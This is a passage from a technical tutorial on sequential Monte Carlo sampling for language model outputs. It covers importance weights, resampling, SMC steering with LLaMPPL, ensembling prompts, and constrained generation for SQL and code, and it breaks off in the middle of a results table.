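# Sequential Monte Carlo for language model outputs, with and without verifiable answers

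## Target distributions, weights and resampling

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), or particle filtering, is a family of algorithms for drawing approximate samples from a probability distribution that is easy to score but hard to sample. An SMC algorithm keeps a population of partial samples, called particles. It extends each particle a little, gives it a weight, and from time to time copies high-weight particles and drops low-weight ones, so that the survivors come to resemble draws from the target distribution. Statisticians and engineers developed the method in the early 1990s for tracking problems, which involve estimating a changing hidden quantity from noisy measurements. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2019) dates its parts earlier, with step-by-step weighting going back to 1969 and resampling by weight to 1987.

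When sequential Monte Carlo is applied to a large language model, the particles are unfinished outputs, and the weights come from a score, which might be produced by a syntax checker, a trained grader, or a model of how a person with certain beliefs would act. The meaning of a high score is clear enough if a program can check the finished answer, but much less clear for a task such as working out what another person believes, where there may be nothing to check against. In either setting, the algorithm can sample its target distribution badly, which more particles or a better way of proposing text will usually fix. The target itself can also be wrong, in which case better sampling only makes the outputs match the wrong distribution more closely.

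### A language model with a score attached

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these probabilities along a text x gives the probability of the whole text:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁x₂) × …

The model defines a distribution over complete texts, and sampling from it is easy. We draw a token, append it, and repeat until the model produces its end-of-text token.

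Now add a potential Φ, a function that gives every text a score of zero or more. It might be 1 for a program that compiles and 0 for one that does not, or it might be a graded mark. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, define the target distribution as

g(x) = p(x)Φ(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(y)Φ(y) over all complete texts y.

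In Bayesian terms, the unmodified model p, the base model, is the prior, Φ is the likelihood and g is the posterior. When Φ takes only the values 0 and 1, g is the base model's distribution restricted to the texts that pass, and Z is the probability that a text sampled from the base model passes. Rejection sampling then draws exact samples from g by generating texts from the base model and discarding the ones that fail, but it needs 1/Z attempts on average for each accepted text. If one text in ten thousand passes, each accepted text takes an average of ten thousand complete generations.

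Sampling directly from g, one token at a time, would avoid this waste, but it would require knowing the average score of the possible continuations of each candidate next token. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text ends in the word "love", which requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that do. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of just twenty tokens.

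In general, there is probably no shortcut that avoids the sum, even when the constraint only fixes the output's length. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) constructs a model that writes m random bits and treats them as true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula. If the values satisfy the formula, the model stops at once; otherwise it writes one more symbol first. The probability that the output has length exactly m + 1, counting the end token, is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ. Anyone who could compute that probability exactly could therefore count the solutions of any such formula. That counting problem is #P-hard, and nobody knows of an efficient method for it or expects one.

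This is a worst-case result about an artificial model, so it does not show that every constraint on every real model is hard. Pachet and Roy point to easy cases. Fixing the opening words is trivial because generation can start from them. For models that summarize the past in a bounded state, dynamic programming allows exact sampling under many constraints. Transformer language models don't belong to this second case, because their next token may depend on everything before it.

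### Where masking goes wrong

The usual workaround is masking, which sets the probability of every forbidden next token to zero before each draw and rescales the rest. Every output then satisfies the rule unless generation reaches a dead end, but the outputs are generally not distributed according to g.

A two-token example shows why masking gives the wrong distribution. Let the first token be A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2, and let the constraint apply only to the second token. The permitted second tokens have a total probability of 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Masking doesn't change the first draw, because both A and B are allowed, so 80% of its outputs begin with A. But the probability that a text begins with A and passes is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that it begins with B and passes is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The total is Z = 0.26, so the correct share of A among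 passing texts is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. Masking overstates this share by a factor of 2.6. Rejection sampling would give the correct share, but it would need an average of just under four attempts per accepted text, whereas masking never rejects one.

The same distortion occurs in real text. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the small model GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions probable under both. Combining the two sets of probabilities token by token, with rescaling at each step, put too much probability on bland strings such as "a great guy" and too little on "Carl Sagan". Combining the probabilities of whole strings avoided this. They also scored the same 200 completions under a prompt that asked outright for a physicist and author. Those scores had a correlation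 of 0.96 with the whole-string scores and 0.09 with the token-by-token scores. This is a toy experiment with one pair of prompts, but the mechanism is the same as in the A/B example, where a token that scores well at its own step can lead to poor completions.

### Importance weights

One can keep the cheap draws and correct them afterwards. Call the distribution that actually produces the text the proposal, q. For any quantity f(x) whose average under the target one wants to know,

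Σ g(x) f(x) = (1/Z) Σ q(x) × [p(x)Φ(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

All that has happened here is a multiplication and division by q. The bracket is the importance weight,

w(x) = p(x)Φ(x) / q(x),

and the equation shows that an average under g equals an average of w × f under q, divided by Z. Setting f to 1 everywhere shows that the average weight under q is Z itself. So the recipe is to draw N texts from q, compute their weights, treat each text's share of the total weight as its estimated probability, and take the mean weight as the estimate of Z. The proposal must be able to produce every text that the target allows, or no weight can bring the missing ones back.

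Let L(h) be the total probability that the base model gives to permitted tokens after the text h. Masking draws a permitted token y with probability p(y | h)/L(h). Dividing the base model's probability p(y | h) by this leaves L(h), so the weight of a text is the product of the L values along it. A particle loses weight wherever the mask removes much of the base model's probability.

Suppose ten masked draws in the example split as expected, into eight A-particles and two B-particles. The A-particles weigh 0.1 each and the B-particles 0.9 each, for a total of 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. The weighted share of A is 0.8/2.6 ≈ 0.31, and the mean weight is 2.6/10 = 0.26. Both are correct, even though the draws came from a distribution that gives A probability 0.8.

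Importance sampling works poorly when the proposal and the target differ greatly. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in fairly general settings it takes about exp(D) samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between target and proposal, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For the single A/B choice, D is about 0.57, and a few samples are enough for a rough estimate. Divergences add across independent choices, so a text with twenty such choices has a D of about 11.3 and requires more than 80,000 samples. With fewer, one particle ends up with nearly all the weight, which is called weight degeneracy.

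### Extend, reweight, resample

SMC applies the corrections while the texts are being generated. It starts with N particles, each an empty text with weight 1, and repeats three steps until every text is complete.

1. **Extend.** For each unfinished particle h, draw a next token y from the proposal q(y | h) and append it.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply the particle's weight by the incremental weight, [p(y | h)/q(y | h)] × [Φ(hy)/Φ(h)].
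3. **Resample.** Draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. Give every survivor the weight W/N, where W is the sum of the old weights.

The first bracket in the incremental weight corrects for the proposal, and equals 1 if the base model proposes the tokens. The second brings in the score, so Φ must be defined for unfinished texts as well as finished ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the same procedure in the more general notation of Feynman-Kac models.

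The scores of partial texts can be chosen almost freely, because the ratios Φ(hy)/Φ(h) along any one text cancel in sequence and leave only the final score (with the score of the empty text set to 1). *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) shows that the estimate of Z stays correct on average whatever the intermediate scores. The one restriction, which *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states as a monotonicity condition, is that a partial text may score zero only if all its completions do, since a particle with zero weight cannot regain weight. Within that limit, the intermediate scores affect how noisy the weights are but not the target. The ideal score for a partial text is the average final score of its completions, which a twist function estimates. In the A/B example,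 the ideal scores would be 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and a proposal that used them would already draw A 31% of the time at the first token.

Without such foresight, the eight A-particles and two B-particles get their unequal weights at the second token. Resampling then replaces them with about three As and seven Bs, all with weight 0.26, and if the text continues, only these new particles are extended. Resampling also adds noise, since ten independent draws might keep one A-particle or six. A common way to reduce this noise is systematic resampling, which lays the weights end to end on a line and uses a single random number to place ten evenly spaced pointers along it. If the A-particles are adjacent on the line, this method always keeps three or four of them.

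Because of the added noise, most implementations resample only if the weights have become uneven. They measure this by the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle holds everything. For the ten particles above it is 2.6² / (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) = 6.76/1.70, or about 4. Naesseth and colleagues give N/2 as a common threshold, Loula and colleagues mention N/3 as an example, and Chan and colleagues use 0.9N. The example would trigger resampling under the thresholds of N/2 and 0.9N but not under N/3, which gives some idea of how much is left to taste.

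Each round of resampling also reduces the number of distinct early histories among the particles, a loss that the effective sample size does not measure. In an illustration by Naesseth and colleagues, all five final particles descend from the same first step, so the estimate for the early part of the sequence is based on one draw. They call this path degeneracy. In text, ten finished outputs may share an opening paragraph and differ only in how they end. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes one countermeasure, which is to apply Metropolis–Hastings moves after resampling. The algorithm proposes random changes to a particle and accepts or rejects them by a rule that preserves the target distribution.

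The estimate of Z comes out as a by-product. If the algorithm resamples at every step and w̄ₜ is the mean incremental weight at step t, then

Ẑ = w̄₁ × w̄₂ × … × w̄_T.

If the sampler skips resampling at some steps, each particle's incremental weights multiply until the next resampling, when the products are averaged across particles. Resetting each survivor's weight to W/N carries this average forward, so the mean of the final weights is Ẑ.

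### What "unbiased" and "consistent" promise

Ẑ is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly Z for any number of particles. The estimate of the target distribution is only consistent. It converges to g as the number of particles grows, but it can be biased when that number is fixed. Neither property guarantees that a single run is accurate. The table works through the A/B example with ten masked draws, for different numbers of A's among them.

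| A-particles out of 10 | Chance of this split | Estimated share of A (true: 0.31) | Ẑ (true: 0.26) | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 27% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 30% | 0.31 | 0.26 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 20% | 0.21 | 0.34 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 9% | 0.14 | 0.42 | 5.3 |

Averaged over all possible splits, Ẑ is exactly 0.26, the true value. The estimated share of A averages 0.39, while the true share is 0.31. With a hundred particles, that bias shrinks to less than 0.01. Most software works with log Ẑ for numerical stability, but log Ẑ is a biased estimate of the true log value. Its average here is about −1.43, against a true value of −1.35, and the bias is always downward.

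In the top row, which describes one run in nine, no B-particle is drawn. All ten weights are then equal, so the effective sample size reaches its maximum even though the estimate is as wrong as it can be. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) warns that a high effective sample size does not rule out problems, although a low one is a sign of them. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) goes further and argues that the formula rests on so many assumptions that it is hard to defend even as an approximation of a true effective sample size. The formula is still useful for deciding when to resample, but it is weak evidence that a run has found the right answer, because it depends only on the particles that the run happened to draw.

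Consistency also does not determine how many particles are needed for a given accuracy. That number depends on the quality of the intermediate scores. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this dependence. Both guarantees concern the distance between the samples and g, so they hold even if Φ rewards the wrong texts.

### Beam search and best-of-n

Beam search and best-of-n are more familiar methods that resemble SMC but have different goals. Beam search also extends several partial texts in parallel and prunes them, but it keeps the highest-scoring ones because it seeks the single most probable text, which can be very untypical. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) found that a translation model of the time gave its highest probability to the empty translation for 51.8% of sentences. Lew and colleagues explain that long texts may be likely as a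 group but share their probability among a huge number of variants, so one very short text can be more probable than any of them. A wider beam makes this worse, whereas more particles bring SMC closer to its target. Best-of-n draws n complete texts and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the base model gives answer C with probability 0.99 and answer D with 0.01, and Φ scores them 0.8 and 0.9. Under g, D has a probability of about 1%, and SMC approaches that figure as particles are added. Best-of-n returns D whenever it appears, which is 63% of the time for n = 100 and over 99% for n = 500, so the base model's strong preference for C eventually has almost no effect. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that best-of-n does not in general approximate the reward-weighted target, but that a softened version, which picks among the n texts at random with a preference for high scores,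 does converge to it. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the error of this version in proportion to 1/n. If the score is reliable, picking the highest-scoring text may be just what a user wants. If it is not, a larger n makes it more likely that a text with a mistakenly high score is chosen, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that quality usually rises with n at first and then falls.

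### Where the score comes from when nobody can check

SMC is partly protected against that decline because the base model still influences g. But nothing in the algorithm tests whether Φ is a good score. *Steering Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, a worked example with a tiny model of children's stories, scores texts with a neural network trained to rate sadness from 0 to 1. In the steered sample, a prince comes home to a sad family instead of the bag of jewelry he found in the ordinary sample. The algorithm would run the same way with a compiler in place of the network, but sadness has no answer key. The way the ratings are combined is also a choice. This example sums the ratings of all the partial texts, so the intermediate scores do not cancel, and a story that is gloomy throughout outranks one that turns sad only in its last line.

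"Nobody can check the answer" covers at least three situations, and Φ means something different in each.

A correct answer may exist but be hidden. For example, an observer cannot look up where a man thinks he left his keys, but can see which drawer he opens. Φ can then be the probability of the observed actions given a hypothesis about his belief, which makes g a true Bayesian posterior. The main weakness is that the model of how beliefs lead to actions may be wrong. An error in that model changes the target, and using more particles will not expose it, but experimenters can at least test the model on staged cases where they know what the person saw.

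The answer may be checkable only with a lot of time or effort. A long proof takes an expert weeks to read, and a drug candidate needs a trial. Here Φ is a forecast of how the check would turn out. Researchers often write this forecast as if it were a likelihood. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), for example, uses a model that scores reasoning steps to represent the probability of an observation o = 1. Nothing has actually been observed, so the notation makes the score look better supported than it is. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, state that true reward models are never available in practice, only ones learned from limited data, noisy feedback or rules of thumb. In principle, researchers can test the forecast by running some of the checks and seeing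 how often it was right.

People may also dispute the answer. If two careful readers disagree about which of two condolence letters is kinder, there may be no correct answer for Φ to predict. Φ then expresses one person's standard or a mixture of several people's. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which best-of-n made answers worse once n went above 16. The preference labels had 25% noise, about the rate at which real annotators disagree. Calling this disagreement "noise" assumes that a correct label exists. Without that assumption, majority vote, average rating and the judgment of one group give different targets, and SMC will sample any of them equally well.

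Questions about other minds can fall under more than one of these headings. Whether a colleague meant a remark as an insult may be a hidden fact about the colleague, with tone and later behavior as evidence. Even after learning what the colleague meant, the people in the room can still disagree about whether the remark was insulting.

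## The steering method of Lew and colleagues

Alexander Lew, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Gabriel Grand and Vikash Mansinghka introduced SMC steering for large language models in a June 2023 workshop paper. They proposed writing a rule into a target distribution and sampling from it with SMC, because prompts and fine-tuning often fail to make a model obey the rule.

The idea had forerunners. Lin and Eisner (2018), in *Neural Particle Smoothing for Sampling from Conditional Sequence Models*, used SMC to label the words of a sentence, for instance with parts of speech. Their sampler picked labels from left to right, using a network that read the sentence from right to left to take account of the words ahead. Two years later, Lew, Tessler and colleagues, in *Leveraging Unstructured Statistical Knowledge in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, put language models inside probabilistic programs, which make random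 choices that a user can condition on evidence. They asked 113 people questions with no single correct answer, such as what object in a kitchen might cost $20, and compared how probable each reply was under their program and under a language model prompted directly. The program gave the higher probability to 71% of the replies about household objects and 73% of those about shopping trips, not counting replies with words outside the language model's vocabulary (about a third of the shopping replies). Predicting the spread of human answers is one way to test a model without an answer key, but it also rewards predicting people's mistakes, such as one participant's answer of "potatoes" when asked for a $10, 60-pound object in a bedroom.

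### Feynman-Kac Transformer models

Lew and colleagues express each task as a Feynman-Kac Transformer model, which has three parts:

- an initial string s₀, usually empty;
- transition kernels Mₜ(sₜ | sₜ₋₁), which give the probability of extending the string sₜ₋₁ to sₜ at step t;
- potentials Gₜ(sₜ₋₁, sₜ), which score that extension with a number of zero or more.

Both the kernels and the potentials may use the language model's probabilities. The target distribution, or posterior, gives a finished text s a probability proportional to

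E[ 1{S = s} × G₁(s₀, S₁) × G₂(S₁, S₂) × … ],

where S₁, S₂, … are the strings that the kernels produce at random, S is the finished one, and 1{S = s} is 1 if S equals s and 0 otherwise. If each kernel appends one token from the base model and each potential is the ratio Φ(sₜ)/Φ(sₜ₋₁), the product collapses to the final score and the posterior is the familiar p(x)Φ(x)/Z. The general form also allows longer steps, such as a word or a line, and potentials that do not cancel.

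In one of their examples, the task is to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. In the simplest model, the kernel draws tokens from the base model, and the potential is 1 if every word is short enough and 0 otherwise. This gives the right posterior, but a particle's weight drops to zero whenever the base model samples a word like "economy" or "interest", which happens often in text about the Federal Reserve.

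A masked kernel avoids these deaths, but it needs a different potential. Suppose the tokenizer splits "inflation" into "infl" and "ation". The mask allows "infl" because it has only four letters. It then forbids "ation", so the kernel must choose from the remaining tokens, which together have perhaps 0.1% of the probability. The result might be "The Fed says infl is", which obeys the rule but makes no sense. Setting the potential to the remaining probability, L(sₜ₋₁), corrects this, as in the A/B example. It multiplies the weight of the "infl" particle by 0.001, and the next resampling almost certainly removes it. A particle that reads "The Fed says it will raise" might keep 60% of its weight, because "rates" is allowed.

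A masked kernel with every potential set to 1 is also a valid Feynman-Kac model. SMC would sample its posterior perfectly, with equal weights on all particles, but the samples would still contain "infl" too often because leaving out the correction makes the target distribution wrong.

### Filling blanks and intersecting prompts

In infilling, the user supplies fragments of a text and the model writes what goes between them. An example is the template "He sold the car [blank] his daughter [blank] piano lessons." At each step the kernel fills one blank with tokens from the base model and then appends the next fragment. The potential is the probability the base model gives that fragment after the text so far. If the kernel fills the first blank with "to pay for", the words "his daughter" are likely to come next. If it fills the blank with "last week.", a lower-case "his" is very improbable and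 the particle loses most of its weight. The kernel also sets how many tokens each blank gets, and that choice becomes part of the prior.

Prompt intersection looks for continuations that are probable after two different prompts a and b. Its target is a product of experts:

g(x) = p(x | a) × p(x | b) / Z.

Lew and colleagues give two models with this posterior. In one, the kernel draws each token using only prompt a, and the potential is the token's probability under prompt b. In the other, the kernel draws each token v with probability proportional to p(v | a, h) × p(v | b, h), where h is the text so far, and the potential is the sum of these products over the whole vocabulary. That sum measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap. The physicist and author prompts might both give "Sagan" a probability of 0.8 after "Carl", for an overlap of at least 0.64. After "a", each prompt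 spreads its probability over hundreds of words, often different ones, so the overlap might be 0.02. The weights thus offset the advantage that bland openings get from agreement on a single token.

A product of experts differs from conditioning on both prompts. If a and b are independent pieces of evidence about x, Bayes' rule gives p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x | a) p(x | b) / p(x). The product leaves out the division by p(x), so it favors texts that already had high probability under p(x). If a and b are the same prompt, the target is proportional to p(x | a)², which is more concentrated on the most probable texts than p(x | a), even though the second prompt adds no information.

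### Writing the model as a program

Lew and colleagues also released LLaMPPL, a Python library that saves users from deriving kernels and potentials by hand. The user writes a function for one step of generation, and the library runs it on every particle. The statements in that function define the model:

| Statement | Effect on the particle | Factor on its weight |
|---|---|---|
| sample(d) | draws a value from distribution d | 1 |
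| sample(d, proposal q) | draws a value v from q instead | d(v)/q(v) |
| condition(c) | none | 1 if c is true, 0 if not |
| observe(d, v) | sets the value to v | d(v) |

The README of the original *LLaMPPL* library has a program that continues "The weather today is expected to be" without using the letter e. Each step samples a token and conditions on its having no e. To avoid losing particles to words like "the", the program passes `sample` a proposal that masks tokens containing e. The factor d(v)/q(v) is then L(h), the same correction as before. In the current version, GenLM's *LLaMPPL*, the program first observes that the next token is not a forbidden one, which multiplies the weight by L(h), and then samples the token. Both programs have the same target.

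The printed sample contains five continuations, none of which contains the letter e. One is "sunny and cool." Two others begin "34° (81°F) in Chicago" and differ only in the wind speed, so they probably descend from one particle. Their temperature conversion is wrong, since 34 °C is 93 °F, and the program had no potential that checked conversions.

Observing a value is equivalent to sampling and then conditioning on having drawn that value, but it loses far fewer particles. Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Steering Language Models*, give the example of a sentence that must contain the word "Glasgow" at a fixed position. If the probability of "Glasgow" after "The year begins" were 0.0001, sampling and conditioning would eliminate about 9,999 of every 10,000 particles with that opening. Observing keeps every particle and multiplies its weight by the probability of "Glasgow"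 after its opening words. Resampling then favors particles whose opening words make "Glasgow" more probable.

In their system, DisCIPL, a large "planner" model writes the LLaMPPL program and many copies of a small "follower" model carry it out. With GPT-4o as planner and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as follower, the system did better than GPT-4o alone on sentences with tight constraints. It also makes errors in the target easier to miss, because the planner writes both the program and the check on the finished text. If the program crashes, the planner gets the error message and tries again, but if the program and the check contain the same misinterpretation of the user's request, the system has no way to catch the error.

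### The shared cache and resampling without replacement

Lew and colleagues adapt SMC to language models with two engineering changes, one of which is a shared cache. After resampling, many particles have the same opening, and a naive implementation would run the network on that opening once for each particle. The cache stores the network's intermediate results in a tree of prefixes, so the network processes each distinct prefix only once.

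The other change is meant to reduce duplicate particles. In many tracking problems, copies of a particle separate at the next step because the state changes by a random continuous amount. But a language model that is nearly certain of the next token extends all copies in the same way, so the extra copies are wasted. SMC steering therefore draws K extensions of each unfinished particle, where K is the expansion factor, and then cuts the N × K candidates back to N without choosing any candidate twice.

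Suppose N = 2 and K = 3, and the six candidates have shares of the weight of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The algorithm finds a constant c such that the values min(1, c × share) add up to N, which here gives c = 2.5. Any candidate for which c × share is at least 1 is certain to be kept, with its weight unchanged. Here that is only the 0.6 candidate. One of the other five is drawn for the remaining place, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.075 and 0.05, and is given a weight of 1/c = 0.4. The candidate with a share of 0.2 therefore has an expected weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as its original weight. This holds for the other candidates too, so the estimate of Z stays unbiased. Ordinary resampling would have picked the 0.6 candidate for both places 36% of the time.

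The scheme never copies a candidate, but separate candidates can be identical. If the kernel gives one token a probability of 0.95, all three extensions of a particle will use that token 86% of the time. When a step is a single token, the extra extensions take little compute because they all come from one next-token distribution. Lew and colleagues say the total compute is close to that of beam search.

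### What the mean of log Ẑ measures

The evidence in the 2023 paper is mostly sample outputs for each kind of task. In its one quantitative comparison, Lew and colleagues ran both models for prompt intersection with an expansion factor of 3 and compared the mean of log Ẑ over 10 runs. Higher means coincided with sentences that looked better to them. In theory, the kernel that uses both prompts should do better, because Chan and colleagues prove that such a kernel makes the incremental weight the same whichever token it draws.

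The mean of log Ẑ is informative because it limits how far the sampler's output can be from the target. The argument is simplest for plain importance sampling. Suppose the algorithm draws N texts from q and returns one of them, xₖ, with a probability proportional to its weight wₖ. The probability of the entire run is

q(x₁) × … × q(x_N) × wₖ/(NẐ).

Now imagine an ideal run in which slot k, picked at random, holds an exact draw from the target g, and the other slots hold draws from q. Its probability is the same expression with q(xₖ) × wₖ/(NẐ) replaced by g(xₖ)/N. Because q(xₖ)wₖ equals Z × g(xₖ), dividing the real run's probability by the ideal run's leaves just Z/Ẑ. The KL divergence between real and ideal runs is the average logarithm of this ratio over real runs, which is log Z − E[log Ẑ]. The returned text is only one part of a run, so its distribution can't diverge from g by more than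 that:

KL(output ‖ g) ≤ log Z − E[log Ẑ].

The same cancellation works for SMC if the run includes the resampling choices. In the earlier A/B example with ten masked draws, the right-hand side of the bound is about 0.08, and the actual divergence is about 0.016.

In real problems log Z is unknown, but it is the same for any two samplers with the same target. The sampler with the higher mean of log Ẑ therefore has the tighter guarantee, although it isn't necessarily closer to the target. The two prompt-intersection kernels share a target, so they can be compared this way. Comparing means across different targets would be meaningless, because doubling every score raises log Ẑ by log 2 without changing the outputs. Even a perfect result would show only that the texts are probable under both prompts, not that they are good.

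### From two prompts to several models

Chan and colleagues extended prompt intersection in 2026. Their "experts" can be different models as well as different prompts, and the product is only one of several ways to combine them. For two experts with equal say, the targets have the form

g(x) = [ (p₁(x)^τ + p₂(x)^τ) / 2 ]^(1/τ) / Z.

Setting τ = 1 gives the average of the two probabilities. The expression approaches their geometric mean, √(p₁p₂), as τ goes to 0, the smaller of the two as τ goes to −∞, and the larger as τ goes to +∞. With the minimum or the geometric mean, a text has probability zero if either expert gives it probability zero. With the average or the maximum, this happens only if both do. The algorithm weights unfinished texts by applying the same formula to their prefix probabilities.

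A small example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a question has one right answer and two tempting wrong ones. In the first case, two experts make different errors. Both give the right answer a probability of 0.3, but one gives the wrong answers 0.6 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.6. In the second case, both experts give the right answer 0.3 and the wrong answers 0.6 and 0.1.

| Target | Probability of the right answer, different errors | Same errors |
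|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Plain product, as in 2023 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

Agreement between the experts helps if they make different errors. If they make the same errors, the minimum and the geometric mean don't help, and the plain product makes the errors worse because it counts the shared preference twice.

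In their main experiments, Chan and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4) on five tasks: sorting words, writing SQL database queries, solving grade-school math problems, answering multiple-choice questions and producing JSON documents that fit a given format. They ran 10 particles with five random seeds on 100 instances of each task, and measured the share of the total weight that fell on correct outputs. They used the answer key only for this measurement, not to compute the weights.

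The ranking of the targets broadly follows the column for different errors. When Llama sorted words under two prompts, the better prompt alone scored 37.1%. The minimum raised this to 43.2% and the geometric mean to 41.2%, while the average scored 37.5% and the maximum 35.3%. On grade-school math, Phi-4 scored 15.4% and 5.3% with each of two prompts alone, and 33.1% with their geometric mean as the target. Such low single-prompt scores suggest that many outputs failed because of their format, so the improvement may have little to do with better reasoning.

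The gains are less uniform than these cases suggest. The minimum beat the better of the two prompts in nine of the 15 pairs of task and model, and in seven of those nine the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. It never beat the better prompt on the multiple-choice questions. Qwen's two math prompts scored 84.8% and 66.8%, and the minimum scored 79.1%, so requiring agreement with the weaker prompt lowered the score by almost six points compared with using the stronger prompt alone. A user without an answer key would not know which prompt was weaker.

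The accuracy of an equal mixture is exactly the mean of the two experts' accuracies, so averaging cannot beat the better expert. This also makes the mixture a useful test of the sampler. Llama's two SQL prompts scored 36.8% and 36.9%, so the exact mixture would score about 36.9%, but the run with 10 particles scored 39.3%, give or take 1.4 points. The difference is most likely sampling error, and it is nearly half the size of the 5.5-point gain from taking the minimum on the same task. Chan and colleagues found that the mixture's score approaches the theoretical value as the number of particles grows.

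They also checked whether better sampling leads to better answers. For the minimum and the geometric mean, runs with a higher log Ẑ mostly had higher accuracy on the same question. For the average and the maximum, the relation was weak and mostly negative. Resampling made almost no difference. Without it, Llama's word-sorting score with the minimum was 43.0% instead of 43.2%, and changing the threshold never moved a score by more than 0.8 points. The improvement over combining the experts token by token therefore came mainly from the importance weights, and plain importance sampling would have done about as well on these fairly short outputs. Resampling should matter more for longer texts, where weight degeneracy is worse.

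The method slows generation. On the JSON task, Llama took 0.33 seconds per instance by itself and 4.62 seconds with two prompts and 10 particles. Models with different vocabularies have to be combined byte by byte, which took 76 to 155 seconds.

### What agreement can establish

Agreement between prompts means that the text is probable under both, and it can be used as a weight without an answer key. It is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the experts' errors differ. Some shared errors are likely, because two prompts to the same model draw on the same training, and different models have often learned from much the same text. Experimenters can count the shared errors on tasks with known answers. Chan and colleagues did not test dialogue or creative writing, where correctness is harder to judge, so their results may not apply to such tasks.

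The physicist-and-author experiment is the closest to a task without verifiable answers. Its standard was another prompt to GPT-2, so it compared the model's predictions under one prompt with its predictions under another. A model could give the same answer to two prompts about what a colleague meant by a remark because the tone makes the meaning clear, or because it has learned one stock interpretation of such remarks. The weight could be equally high in both cases.

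## Code, SQL and molecules checked during generation

A program can check some kinds of text before they are finished. If a database query asks for a column that its table doesn't have, nothing added later will fix the error, so a sampler can immediately drop the particle holding that query. Loula and colleagues built a system around such checks and tested it on code, database queries, molecules and planning problems. Their results are the strongest evidence that SMC improves a language model's answers when programs can check partial output.

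### Cheap and expensive potentials

The system sorts potentials by how long they take to evaluate. The sampler can apply a fast potential to every possible next token. One example is a grammar that checks whether a string could still become a valid query. Commercial services already use grammars as masks. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the OpenAI API as an example, and notes that a masked output can still be invalid if it reaches its length limit before closing its brackets. A slow potential, such as running the code, takes too long to apply to every candidate. In Loula and colleagues' experiments, checking a partial SQL query took about 31 milliseconds per token. At that rate, checking 100,000 candidates would take more than 50 minutes for every token of output.

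The cheap potentials therefore go into the proposal and the expensive ones into the weights. Let x be the text so far and E the product of the expensive potentials. The sampler masks the tokens that the grammar forbids, draws the next token y from the rest, evaluates E once on the result, and updates the weight:

w ← w × L(x) × E(xy)/E(x)

L(x) is again the total probability the base model gives to the permitted tokens, and it corrects for the masking. If E is a pass-or-fail check, the ratio E(xy)/E(x) is 1 while the text keeps passing and 0 as soon as it fails.

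Suppose a database has a singer table with a singer_id column and a concert table without one. A grammar written for this database rules out "SELECT song_id FROM singer", because no table has a song_id column. It allows "SELECT singer_id FROM concert", because it checks only that the column exists in some table. The expensive potential checks which table each column belongs to, and gives this query a weight of zero once its FROM clause is complete.

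For Python, each step is a full line rather than a token, because Python can't run half a statement. Stepping by line also means the sampler compares particles at similar points in their programs.

### Four tasks and seven methods

Loula and colleagues chose four tasks, each with its own checks.

| Task | Cheap potential | Expensive potential | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL: turn a question into a database query | SQL grammar | Every column belongs to its table | Query returns the same result as the reference query |
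| Data science: write Python code for a described problem | None | Code so far runs on the prompt's test case without an error | Program passes the benchmark's tests |
| Molecules: write a new molecule after seeing 20 examples | Grammar of SMILES, a text notation for molecules | Atoms and rings have permissible bonds | Drug-likeness, from 0 to 1 |
| Goal inference: turn a described arrangement of blocks into a planning language | Grammar of the planning language | Goal so far holds at the end of a known correct plan | Goal matches the reference |

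The experiments used 10 particles and Llama models with 8 billion parameters, or 70 billion for data science. For every task except molecules, the score is the share of the total weight that falls on correct answers.

| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
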